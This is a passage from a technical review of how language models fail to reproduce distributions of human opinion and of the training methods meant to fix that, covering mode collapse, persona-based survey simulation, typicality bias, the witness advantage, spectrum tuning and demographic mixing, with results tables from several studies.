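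The model matched the target distributions much more closely when one call asked for 20 draws at once. Across five targets, the average total variation distance was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for single draws. The lists came out in almost the same order every time, so the model was composing a list with the right proportions rather than drawing 20 times. This isn't very informative, though, because the prompt stated the target.

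The survey test is harder because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues used 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales and 100 personas defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party.

| Method (GPT-4o, July 2026) | Average distance from Pew results |
|---|---|
| One answer from each persona | 0.46 |
| One answer from each persona, with personas matched to the people who answered that question | 0.48 |
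| One answer from each persona, with varied wording and option order | 0.36 |
| One call asking for the public's percentages | 0.22 |

To find out why the personas did so badly, the researchers ran each of 100 persona-question pairs 50 times. In 57 pairs, the answer never changed, and in 80, one answer appeared in more than 90 percent of calls. Real people who share six demographic traits still disagree. If 60 percent of the people with some profile favor a policy and the model always answers "favor" for that profile, the total leaves out the other 40 percent, however well the researcher has chosen the profiles.

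Reordering the options and rewording the question changed some of these fixed answers. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. Jang and colleagues can't explain why reordering the options changes an otherwise stable answer.

Asking for percentages worked better than using personas even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate. Their average distance there was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas. But Pew's results are public, and the model may have been trained on some of them, so the percentages could be less accurate for a population that nobody has polled.

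Other models can follow a stated split more closely. In September 2026, *Sample What You Say* tested small models on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, with each option's target probability given to three decimals. Over 250 draws per question, the median excess total variation distance was 0.26 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the split

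A 70/30 split requires the scores of the two answers to differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. When the prompt asked GPT-4o for this split, the scores differed by 14.75, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Temperature divides this gap, so restoring the split would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,600 to 1. Asking for the split widened the gap, which was only 6.50 when the prompt didn't mention any percentages.

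Raising the limit wouldn't help much. A temperature of 17 would also shrink the gaps between the two letters and the tens of thousands of other tokens, so most draws would probably be neither A nor B. Each question would also need its own temperature. For a 50/30/20 target, the gap between the top two answers was 3.75, which requires a temperature of about 7. A five-way target would require at least 56. If the model ranks a minority's answer first, that answer stays first at every temperature.

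On 13 of the survey questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the personas' average distance from the Pew results only slightly, from 0.479 to 0.463.

### Stated percentages and likely answers

In October 2026, Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared stated percentages with token probabilities in *Speak vs. Know*. They asked Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B to answer World Values Survey questions as people from each of 66 countries and regions. On 37 percent of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. On those questions, an operator who always takes the most likely token would never see the answer to which the model gave the highest percentage.

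The stated percentages were also more spread out than the token probabilities. Entropy, which rises as a distribution spreads out, averaged 0.77 for the human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities. The percentages were closer to the human distributions overall, mostly because they were less concentrated, since their top answers were hardly more accurate than those of the token probabilities.

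When OLMo-3.1-32B stated percentages without being told which country to represent, Mongolia was the second-closest match of all the countries and regions compared, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is spread almost evenly across the options, so a guess that gives each option a similar percentage will be close to it. A high score for stated percentages therefore doesn't show that the model has information about a population, let alone that its answers vary as the population's do.

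### When the variety disappears

Developers of some open models publish both the base version and the version tuned to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues gave three such pairs five target distributions and measured the average distance between each target and 200 draws.

| Model (July 2026) | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
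| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

OLMo-2 7B has public checkpoints from every training stage. Its distance was 0.236 after pretraining and 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It rose to 0.411 after direct preference optimization and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. More training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of pretraining, largely on code, had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than the ordinary base model's.

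The base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts had none, which may have helped the base models. To avoid this problem, the researchers also added various fractions of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model, using the same prompt throughout. For OLMo-2's supervised stage, the distance was 0.236 with none of the difference added, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125 percent. The prompt format therefore can't explain the whole gap, at least in models of this size.

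Tuning made the models less reliable, but the base models weren't reliable either. All three failed both five-way targets, with distances of 0.30 or more.

Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar pattern in free-text opinions in August 2026, using 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. In one test, the model answered in its own words as a survey participant, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. In the other test, the model stated the percentages.

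| Model | Distance when answering as participants | Distance when stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo-3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo-3 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.185 |

The tuned models were much worse at producing varied answers, even at a temperature of 1.5, but usually somewhat better at estimating percentages. So the collapse isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. The base models' results are less impressive than they look, because giving each option an equal share would have produced a distance of 0.271. The base models did better at reproducing which demographic groups disagree. Differences between groups were about 70 percent of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the tuned ones, which suggests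 that the tuned models were producing stereotypes.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, October 2026) attributes most of the change to supervised fine-tuning. It uses 96 prompts that each have many valid answers, such as "Name a tree." In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among 105 other models rose from 23 percent in the base version to 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and was 57 or 58 percent in the later stages. In Tülu 3 8B, a model from another family, the later stages slightly reversed the change.

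Part of that jump reflects the base model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared only the probabilities of the leading candidates, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B already ranked the most common answer first in 68 percent of categories. Supervised fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the answer's average share of the candidates' probability from 44 to 58 percent. In the test of following stated odds, preference optimization added as much distance in OLMo-2 as supervised fine-tuning did. That test measures a different ability from picking a word, so no single training stage accounts for both results.

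### What one-sided training does to the other view

These comparisons use models as their developers trained them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer controlled the training themselves. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism, and trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward one side or the other.

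Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before they had seen the whole training set once. This included questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. The models also tended to favor the trained side in free-form answers. The collapse itself is unsurprising, because supervised training on one answer rewards giving that answer with certainty. The spread to new topics is more informative, because it suggests that the models learned a general preference for one value.

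The models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly asked them to. Direct preference optimization and RLHF had the same effect, and a weaker KL penalty made it stronger. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested value. Training it only to identify the matching option restored much of the lost ability and changed its default answers little, so a model can give a narrow range of answers by default without losing the ability to represent other views.

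This ability declined later in training for free-form answers than for multiple-choice ones. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, so a multiple-choice test alone would have exaggerated the loss. By default, the researchers count each multiple-choice question for whichever side has the higher probability, so a 51/49 split scores the same as a 99/1 split. They don't claim that the experiment represents deployed models, which learn from many objectives at once.

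### Typicality bias

Preference data could cause some of the narrowing even if annotators had no opinion about the substance of an answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame typicality bias, the preference for familiar-sounding text. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + τ · log π_ref(y) + noise,

where r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and τ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum for standard RLHF gives

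π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + τ/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β).

Without the bias, two equally good answers would keep the odds they had in the base model. With a positive τ, training exaggerates those odds. If τ is 0.57 and β is 0.1, training raises the odds to the power of 6.7, and a 60/40 split between equally good answers becomes 94/6.

The test in *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of τ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

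This is good evidence that annotators reward likely-sounding text, but weaker evidence about why. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. The test also used average log-probabilities per token, but the formula applies to whole responses, so the 94/6 figure only illustrates the mechanism.

Typicality bias among annotators can't be the whole explanation either. Mistral-7B's developer describes its tuning as supervised, without RLHF, and the tuned version was still much worse than its base at following stated odds. Parikh's most common answers also usually weren't the most common words. Among the answers models gave in each category, the top answer was the word used most often in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more frequent than "carrot," but almost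 every model named a carrot when asked for a vegetable.

### Evidence of too much variety

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that tuned models are not always too narrow. They divide the chance that two independent model answers to the same question match by the chance that two people's answers match. If people split 60/40, their chance of matching is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, so a model that always gives the same answer would have a ratio of about 1.9. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary more than people's.

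In September 2026 tests on US and international surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which is a clear collapse in the variety of answers. On programming problems, where variety was measured by comparing the structure of whole programs, the four models' ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did. The direction of the error depended on the model and the task. The ratio doesn't reflect which answer is more popular, so a model that reverses a 60/40 split has a ratio of exactly 1.

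In July 2026, Ku, Liu and colleagues gave language models the answers of Taiwanese voters to 28 survey questions and asked them to predict each voter's answers to 14 others (*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*). They divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. The ratio averaged 0.85 for gpt-oss 120B, 0.84 for Qwen3.5 27B and 0.67 for Gemma3 27B. It was 0.72 for a random forest, an ordinary statistical method, which they trained on about 960 of the voters.

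We should expect some narrowing from any good predictor. If 60 of 100 people with identical profiles choose the same option, that option is the best guess for each of them. Simulated surveys that ask for one best guess per person will therefore look too uniform even if nothing went wrong in training. This can't explain why GPT-4o gave the same answer 200 times when the prompt asked for a 70/30 split. On the most divisive question, whether Taiwan should be independent or unify with China, the predictions of gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 varied more than the real answers, with ratios of predicted to real variation of 1.24 and 1.12.

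### Tests of newer commercial models

Jang and colleagues repeated their 70/30 test on newer models. The most common answer appeared in 77 percent of calls to GPT-5.4, 99 percent of calls to Gemini 3 Flash and every call to Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 came close to the 70 percent target, though it did much worse on some other targets.

The prompt's language can affect the spread of answers as much as the choice of model. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models in June 2026 to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times per question, and scored the results from 0 for a fixed answer to 1 for an even spread. On text questions in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. In Chinese, Kimi K2.5's score fell to 0.18.

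Parikh's census covers the most recent models, with most of the answers collected in September and early October 2026. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees that the 105 models named, whereas 31 percent of people named it first. Across 20 categories with human data, the top answer's share averaged 69 percent among models and 36 percent among people. The comparison is rough because the human data come from US undergraduates around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could. However, people were more uniform than the models when asked for a country, with 66 percent naming the United States while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

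Parikh also measured, in bits, how surprising each model's answers are given the other models' answers. Each additional bit means the answers are half as likely, on average, among those models.

| Model | Score in bits (census of October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 |

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more conventional over successive releases, while several recent Claude models have become less so. But a model can score high for unconventional answers without spreading its answers widely. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 partly because it named gouda, a cheese that models rarely choose, in all eight runs.

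Some of this uniformity comes from how companies serve their models. Requesting a temperature of 0 made no difference to 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, which suggests that their providers ignore the setting. For 25 models that let users switch off reasoning, the average score rose from 1.54 bits with default settings to 2.10 bits without reasoning.

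Removing the instruction to answer in one word left "oak" at 95 percent, so the concentration doesn't depend on the one-word format. The change did move the top painter from Picasso to Van Gogh and reorder the models considerably. These results may not apply to topics like abortion, where developers may have trained their models to decline or to present several views.

For actual opinions, Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only one leading commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked it only to state percentages. Its average distance from the Pew results was 0.142, the smallest in the study. They didn't sample answers from it in the role of a survey participant, and they couldn't compare it with its base version because the leading companies don't release base versions.

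## Training experiments that try to produce a chosen distribution

A developer who wants a model's answers to follow a particular lottery can either collect people's comparisons and let the training method turn them into probabilities, or specify the probabilities and train the model to reproduce them. The second method has worked much better so far, but the developer still has to find out what the probabilities should be.

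### Learning from comparisons

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether real training produces the lotteries that the theorems predict. They used the five voters from the color example and three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model without instruction tuning. They turned one copy into a reward model, trained another against it with ordinary RLHF, and trained the third by self-play, a form of Nash learning in which a model's answers compete with each other. A program generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly picking two colors and one voter at random and recording which color the voter preferred.

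| Voters | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red | Blue |
| The same voters without green | Blue | Blue |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | Green | About a third each |

Where the table names one color, the model gave it nearly all the probability. As the Borda scores predict, the RLHF model's answer changed when green was added to the ballot. In the cycle, all three colors have the same Borda score, so chance differences in the sample determined the RLHF model's answer. A maximal lottery is much less sensitive to such differences. With about 680 comparisons for each pair, they would typically change a color's probability by only about three percentage points.

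The test was easy, with one-word answers and plenty of data. It confirms that self-play can find a maximal lottery, but that lottery leaves out the favorite color of the two minority voters.

Kim and colleagues tested their cap rule, which is meant to represent such voters, and measured how much majority support it gives up. They took 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies from the public MovieLens dataset and drew 100,000 comparisons from them in each of 50 runs, without using a language model. The win rate is the chance that a random person prefers a movie drawn from the method's lottery to one picked uniformly at random. The proportionality level is the lowest ratio, across all movies, of a movie's probability in the lottery to its share of first choices. It is 1 if the lottery matches random dictatorship and 0 if somebody's favorite never appears.

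| Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.7784 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.7712 | 0 |
| Cap rule | 0.5987 | 0.4869 |
| Cap rule adjusted to favor the highest cap as strongly as possible | 0.7784 | 0 |

Under the plain cap rule, even the worst-represented movie appeared about 49 percent as often as it would under random dictatorship. The theorem guarantees only about 26 percent here, because the 20 caps averaged 0.19 and so summed to about 3.8. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favorite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under a cap rule with a mild adjustment toward the majority (*k* = 1).

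The results were much weaker when Kim and colleagues applied the rule to a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They wrote ten questions about favorite colors, each with ten possible answers, and drew 10,000 comparisons from the rankings of 1,000 artificial voters. They measured the win rate against the model's answers before training.

| Training | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|
| Cap rule, *k* = 0 | 0.6157 | 0.0883 |
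| Cap rule, *k* = 0.0001 | 0.6880 | 0.0235 |
| Cap rule, *k* = 0.01 | 0.6961 | 0.0183 |
| Cap rule, *k* = 1 | 0.8429 | 0.0003 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.8566 | 0.0000 |

Even in the best case, some color appeared at only 9 percent of its first-choice share. The rule can't explain this shortfall, because with ten answers it guarantees every answer at least 20 percent of its share. It can't explain the rest of the table either, because setting *k* to 1 changes the odds between two colors by a factor of at most 2.7, while the proportionality level fell by a factor of about 300. Something in the training must have made the model depart from the probabilities that the rule prescribes. Too little data may have contributed. Ten colors form 45 pairs, so if the comparisons were spread evenly over the questions, each pair had only about 22, and a pairwise share estimated from 22 votes is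 typically off by about 11 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also trained the model on 52,000 ordinary prompts. GPT-4.1 stood in for groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different writing styles, and supplied their comparisons. For style, the cap rule reached a proportionality level of 0.50, compared with 0.38 for direct preference optimization. For expertise, the levels were almost the same, at 0.14 and 0.13. GPT-4.1 also decided which group each response suited, and the researchers think its errors obscured the effect of *k*. They call the results initial evidence that the method can scale.

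In an earlier experiment with comparisons by real people, Xiao and colleagues (2024) applied the conditional version of preference matching to two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses and calculated the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reward model's split of probability over the pair.

| Model | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
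|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.16 | 0.68 |

These are improvements of 29 and 41 percent, but the match was still poor. A model would score 1.57 if, in every pair, it always gave the response that the reward model favors only 21 percent of the time. As the match improved, Llama-2's average response grew from 108 tokens to 254, close to the longest in the experiment, and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. When the researchers made the rewards ten times as large, the improvement shrank to 13 percent at best. They trained the models to match the reward model's preferences throughout, and didn't test how well those preferences matched the annotators' own split.

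### Rewarding each draw for being rare

If the developer already knows the target probabilities, the main difficulty is that reinforcement learning requires a reward for each response, but no single response can be right or wrong. For example, if a model should answer A 60 percent of the time, answering A once is not an error. Errors can be detected only across a set of responses.

*Sample What You Say* solves this problem within group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, gives each a reward and subtracts the group's average from it. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

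If every response in a group is rewarded by the whole group's distance from the target, subtracting the group's average reward leaves the model nothing to learn from any group. Suppose the target is 60 percent A and 40 percent B, and a group of ten draws has nine As and one B. The distance is 0.3, so every response gets a reward of −0.3. The average is also −0.3, and subtracting it leaves zero for every response.

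The paper's alternative, the witness advantage, compares each response with the rest of the group. Its reward is

2 × (target probability of this answer − share of the *other* responses that gave this answer).

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Draws | 9 | 1 |
| Share of the other nine draws | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0/9 = 0 |
| Reward | −0.58 | 0.80 |
| Reward minus the group average of −0.44 | −0.14 | 1.24 |

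The single B gets a large positive reward because the group has too few Bs, and each A gets a small negative one. Suppose a model has only one adjustable score for each answer and starts at 90/10. GRPO averages the changes to these scores from the ten draws. With a step size of 1, A's score falls by 0.124 and B's rises by 0.124, which moves the odds from 9:1 to about 7:1, so the model now answers A 87.5 percent of the time. The changes shrink as the split approaches 60/40. With six As and four Bs, the rewards after subtraction are only −0.02 for each A and 0.03 for each B.

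Before the group average is subtracted, the rewards on average move the model in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. To achieve this, the formula leaves out the response it is scoring. A response always matches itself, so counting it would make every answer look more common than it is and push the model toward fewer answers. Subtracting the group average brings back a little of this bias, but with the researchers' groups of 64 responses, it moves the optimum by a total variation distance of at most 0.016.

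The size of the reward matters for rare views. The researchers also tried using only its sign, +1 for an underproduced answer and −1 for an overproduced one. This worked about as well as the full reward on most targets but failed on those with many unlikely outcomes. In a group of 64 responses, an answer with a target of 0.1 percent is usually absent from the other 63, so it gets +1 almost every time it appears. Training keeps raising its probability until it reaches about 1.1 percent, roughly ten times too high. On these targets, the median distance ended at 0.60 with signs alone and 0.10 with the full reward.

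### From coin flips to stated opinion splits

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 80 target distributions from five standard families, such as biased coins and binomial distributions. They measured error as excess total variation distance, which subtracts the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance in the same number of draws. The median fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on the training targets outside one difficult family, and from 0.483 to 0.161 for new parameters in the same families, such as a coin with a different bias.

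The hardest test used 100 targets from five families absent from training. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Method | Excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
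| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Some of what the model learned carried over and cut the error by 36 percent, but the remaining distance of 0.376 is still far from accurate sampling. Supervised training did better than the witness advantage on the familiar families, so its main drawback is that it damages the model's other abilities.

Opinion questions with a few options were easier. In a separate run, the researchers trained the model on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and on drawing colored balls from an urn. Each prompt stated the probabilities and asked for one draw. On test prompts, the excess distance fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, whereas the best of four temperatures left it at 0.25. The training also removed 61 to 72 percent of the error on a task not included in training, which was to draw a demographic group's book preferences from stated probabilities. The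 model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

Training removed 56 to 69 percent of the error on prompts that left out the probabilities, where the model had to infer them from the respondent's country or the balls in the urn. This is the most relevant result for mirroring because it suggests that a developer may not have to state the split in every prompt. Some of the gain, however, could come from the model spreading its answers more widely rather than from knowledge of the respondents' countries.

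*MaD-RL* (2026) uses a similar method and combines the target distribution with an ordinary reward for doing the task well. In its experiments with uneven targets, training with measures based on KL divergence or the related Jensen-Shannon divergence brought models closer to the target than training with squared distance, the measure behind the witness advantage. This is probably because squared distance adds little penalty when a small minority view disappears. Suppose the target is 58, 40 and 2 percent. A model at 60/40/0 and a model at 60/38/2 have the same squared distance from it, although only the first has eliminated a view. Forward KL is infinite for the first model and less than 0.001 for the second.

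### Methods that need less than an exact target

Few prompts come with a table of probabilities, and other approaches ask the developer for different information.

| Approach | What the developer supplies | Changes the model's weights | Result on new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness advantage | Probabilities for each training prompt | yes | 36% less excess distance than the untrained model |
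| Spectrum tuning | Many people's individual answers | yes | Closer than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equal in 10, worse in 1 |
| Survey fitting | Survey percentages or individual answers | yes | 32 to 46% closer than the best alternatives in one study |
| Demographic mixing | Population statistics | no | 8 to 26% closer than an earlier mixing method |
| Verbalized sampling | Only a prompt | no | 12% less excess distance than ordinary sampling |

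The percentages come from different tests with different baselines, so they don't rank the approaches.

#### Spectrum tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train a model on samples without showing it any percentages. They gathered over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, people's preferences among chatbot responses, and random numbers. Each training text describes a task and then lists many outputs in random order, often all from one person. The model is trained to predict the outputs but not the description, and it goes through the data only once so that it doesn't memorize individual answers.

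Training a model on many people's answers to the same question uses the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer "yes." If the model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its average loss is −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is 0.6. Data for training chatbots often contain only one answer to each prompt, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with certainty, even if the public is divided.

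Sorensen and colleagues tested models from three families on seven datasets from sources outside the training data. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and higher the more they differ, averaged 0.069 after spectrum tuning, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the developers' instruction-tuned versions. So the base models already had most of spectrum tuning's advantage over instruction tuning. But the divergence covers only valid answers, and the base models gave those only about half their probability when they had no examples to follow. Spectrum tuning raised that share above 90 percent.

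Spectrum tuning also brought the average to 0.069 when the researchers started from the instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning had evidently not erased what the models needed to represent a spread of answers. The resulting models are not good chatbots, though. They perform about as well as base models on general tests but worse than instruction-tuned ones, and they often ignore requests such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single answer may conflict with representing a distribution faithfully, in which case developers might need a separate model for each goal.

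#### Fitting survey results

Another option is to train directly on survey percentages. One Pew question asks how much priority the US government should give to increasing spending on education. Of the respondents, 53.8 percent answered "a top priority," 34.0 percent "important, but not a top priority," 8.2 percent "a lower priority" and 3.9 percent "should not be done." The developer trains the model to give these probabilities to the corresponding letters, A to D.

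*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) fine-tuned models on SubPOP, a new collection of survey data 6.5 times as large as earlier ones. This reduced the Wasserstein distance between the models' and people's answer distributions by 32 to 46 percent compared with the best alternatives. The improvement extended to topics, survey series and demographic groups absent from the training data, which is the broadest evidence that fine-tuned models can estimate opinion on questions they weren't trained on.

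In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) separated this kind of learning from simply flattening the distribution of answers. Jo fitted a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, to 70 percent of the questions in OpinionQA and compared the result with the effect of changing the temperature.

| Method | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
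| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Fitted model, on unseen questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question, using the true answers | 0.11 |

Flattening every answer by the same amount achieved more than half of the fitted model's improvement. This also makes Jo's results across topics harder to interpret. Jo trained models on one topic at a time, such as religion or COVID-19, and nearly every model also moved closer to public opinion on the other topics. The largest improvements were on topics related to the training topic, such as trust in institutions after training on politics, which suggests that the models learned something about opinion. But a model that had only learned to spread probability more evenly across the answers would also improve on almost every topic.

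Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as one asking for something besides books that people read, with 100 people's answers to each. Since an answer can take several tokens, the program first converted the share of people who gave each answer into token-by-token probabilities. The average total variation distance on unseen questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and on a fifth of the questions the fitted model still produced none of the people's answers.

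The side effects were hard to predict. Training on OpinionQA lowered the model's accuracy on nearly all the general-knowledge topics that Jo reports, while training on *Family Feud* raised it. But the *Family Feud* model cut off about a third of its short stories and told the setup of a joke without the punchline, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words.

Skobelev and colleagues trained their four small models on individual answers from three large surveys, one survey at a time. With more than about 3,000 examples, two answers from a model were about as likely to match as two people's answers, and the median ratio of these probabilities was within 10 percent of 1 for every model and survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to that level, but early in training on one US survey its answers matched more than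 twice as often as people's before it recovered. The final result also held for people whose answers were not in the training data, although that is an easier test than new questions.

The same researchers prove that the two chances of matching differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the difference to 10 percentage points. A model that fits the human answers well enough therefore can't remain collapsed.

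#### Mixing demographic groups

Surveys don't exist for every question or country. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate opinion from population statistics alone, without training the model.

1. A language model picks the traits that matter for the question from a fixed list. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. A program combines the traits into groups and calculates each group's size from public statistics. It assumes that the traits are independent, so if half of a country is female and a fifth is over 65, it takes women over 65 to be a tenth of the population. A language model then removes implausible combinations.
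3. A language model writes several different perspectives for each group.
4. For each perspective, the model's token probabilities give a distribution over the survey's answers. The program averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

The output is an estimate of the split, and a separate program could draw answers from it. On 28,763 question-country pairs, and on a subset about health and the environment, the estimates were 8.4 to 26.4 percent closer to the survey results than those of Modular Pluralism, which averages models trained on text from different communities. The improvement came mostly from questions on which no answer had more than 60 percent support. The main comparison doesn't include a baseline that gives every option an equal share, which would show how much of the gain comes from spreading the estimates more evenly across the options.

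In one test, writing several perspectives for each group instead of one reduced the average distance to the survey results from 0.314 to 0.211. It also brought the estimates for individual groups closer to those groups' real answers, so the totals did not improve only because errors canceled out. This fits the earlier finding that a single persona's answers seldom vary.

Weighting the groups equally worked slightly better overall than weighting them by population, with a distance of 0.276 instead of 0.284 for Qwen3-14B, for example. Population weights would give the right total if every group's estimate were accurate. But Wu and colleagues found that estimates for larger groups tended to be less accurate, so equal weights probably helped by limiting the influence of the worst estimates. A developer who wants to represent people equally would have to choose between the weights that are fair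 in principle and the ones that happened to predict better.

Wu and colleagues also compared their method with a survey-fitting method by Yong Cao and coauthors. They trained four models on the results of 730 questions and tested them on 1,191 others.

| Model | Simple prompt naming the country | Survey fitting | Demographic mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
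| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.394 | 0.539 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.406 | 0.314 | 0.281 |

Survey fitting produced both the best and the worst results in the table. It left Qwen2.5-7B further from public opinion on new questions than a simple prompt did. The same training settings may not suit every model, so a developer would need to test a fitted model on surveys it hasn't seen.

#### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in their paper on typicality bias, needs only a different prompt. The user asks for several responses with a probability for each, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. The model no longer has to produce randomness itself, but the method works only if the probabilities it writes are good.

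In *Sample What You Say*, verbalized sampling lowered a small model's excess distance on unfamiliar families of distributions only from 0.589 to 0.518. The model could usually name the distribution and its parameters, but the lists of probabilities it wrote had a median distance of 0.71 from the target. The method would probably work better with a stronger model on survey questions, since GPT-4o's stated percentages were much closer to Pew's results than the answers it gave as individual personas.

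### Small models, artificial voters and supplied targets

The language models trained on comparisons in these experiments had between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, and results for the witness advantage exist only for a model with 1.5 billion. The effect of size is hard to guess, because larger untrained models were no better than the small one at sampling from the unfamiliar distributions, but GPT-5.4 came close to following a 70/30 instruction without any such training.

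The clearest successes also involve answers that a program can sort without error, such as a letter, a number or a color. For longer text, the developer needs a classifier to decide which position each response takes, and its mistakes mostly affect minority positions. Suppose the target is 90/10 and the classifier mislabels one response in ten on each side. A model that never gives the minority's answer would appear to match the target perfectly, because the classifier would count a tenth of the model's answers as minority ones. *Sample What You Say* suggests replacing exact categories with a measure of how similar two responses are, but leaves this for future work.

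Simulated voters make the experiments on comparisons easier to check, because the researchers know the correct lottery. They also remove most of the difficulties of real annotation. Each one has a complete, consistent ranking and can answer any number of questions about it, while many real datasets have only one vote on each pair of responses.

Methods that start from a target avoid this problem, but a target taken from a survey reflects people's opinions, which may differ from the answers they want from a chatbot. None of these experiments trained a language model on real people's comparisons and then checked its answers against the same people's first choices.

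## Studies of which AI answers people choose and approve

A few recent studies showed people actual AI responses and asked which they preferred, whether they approved of them, or whether the responses represented their own view.

### Preferred responses in five countries

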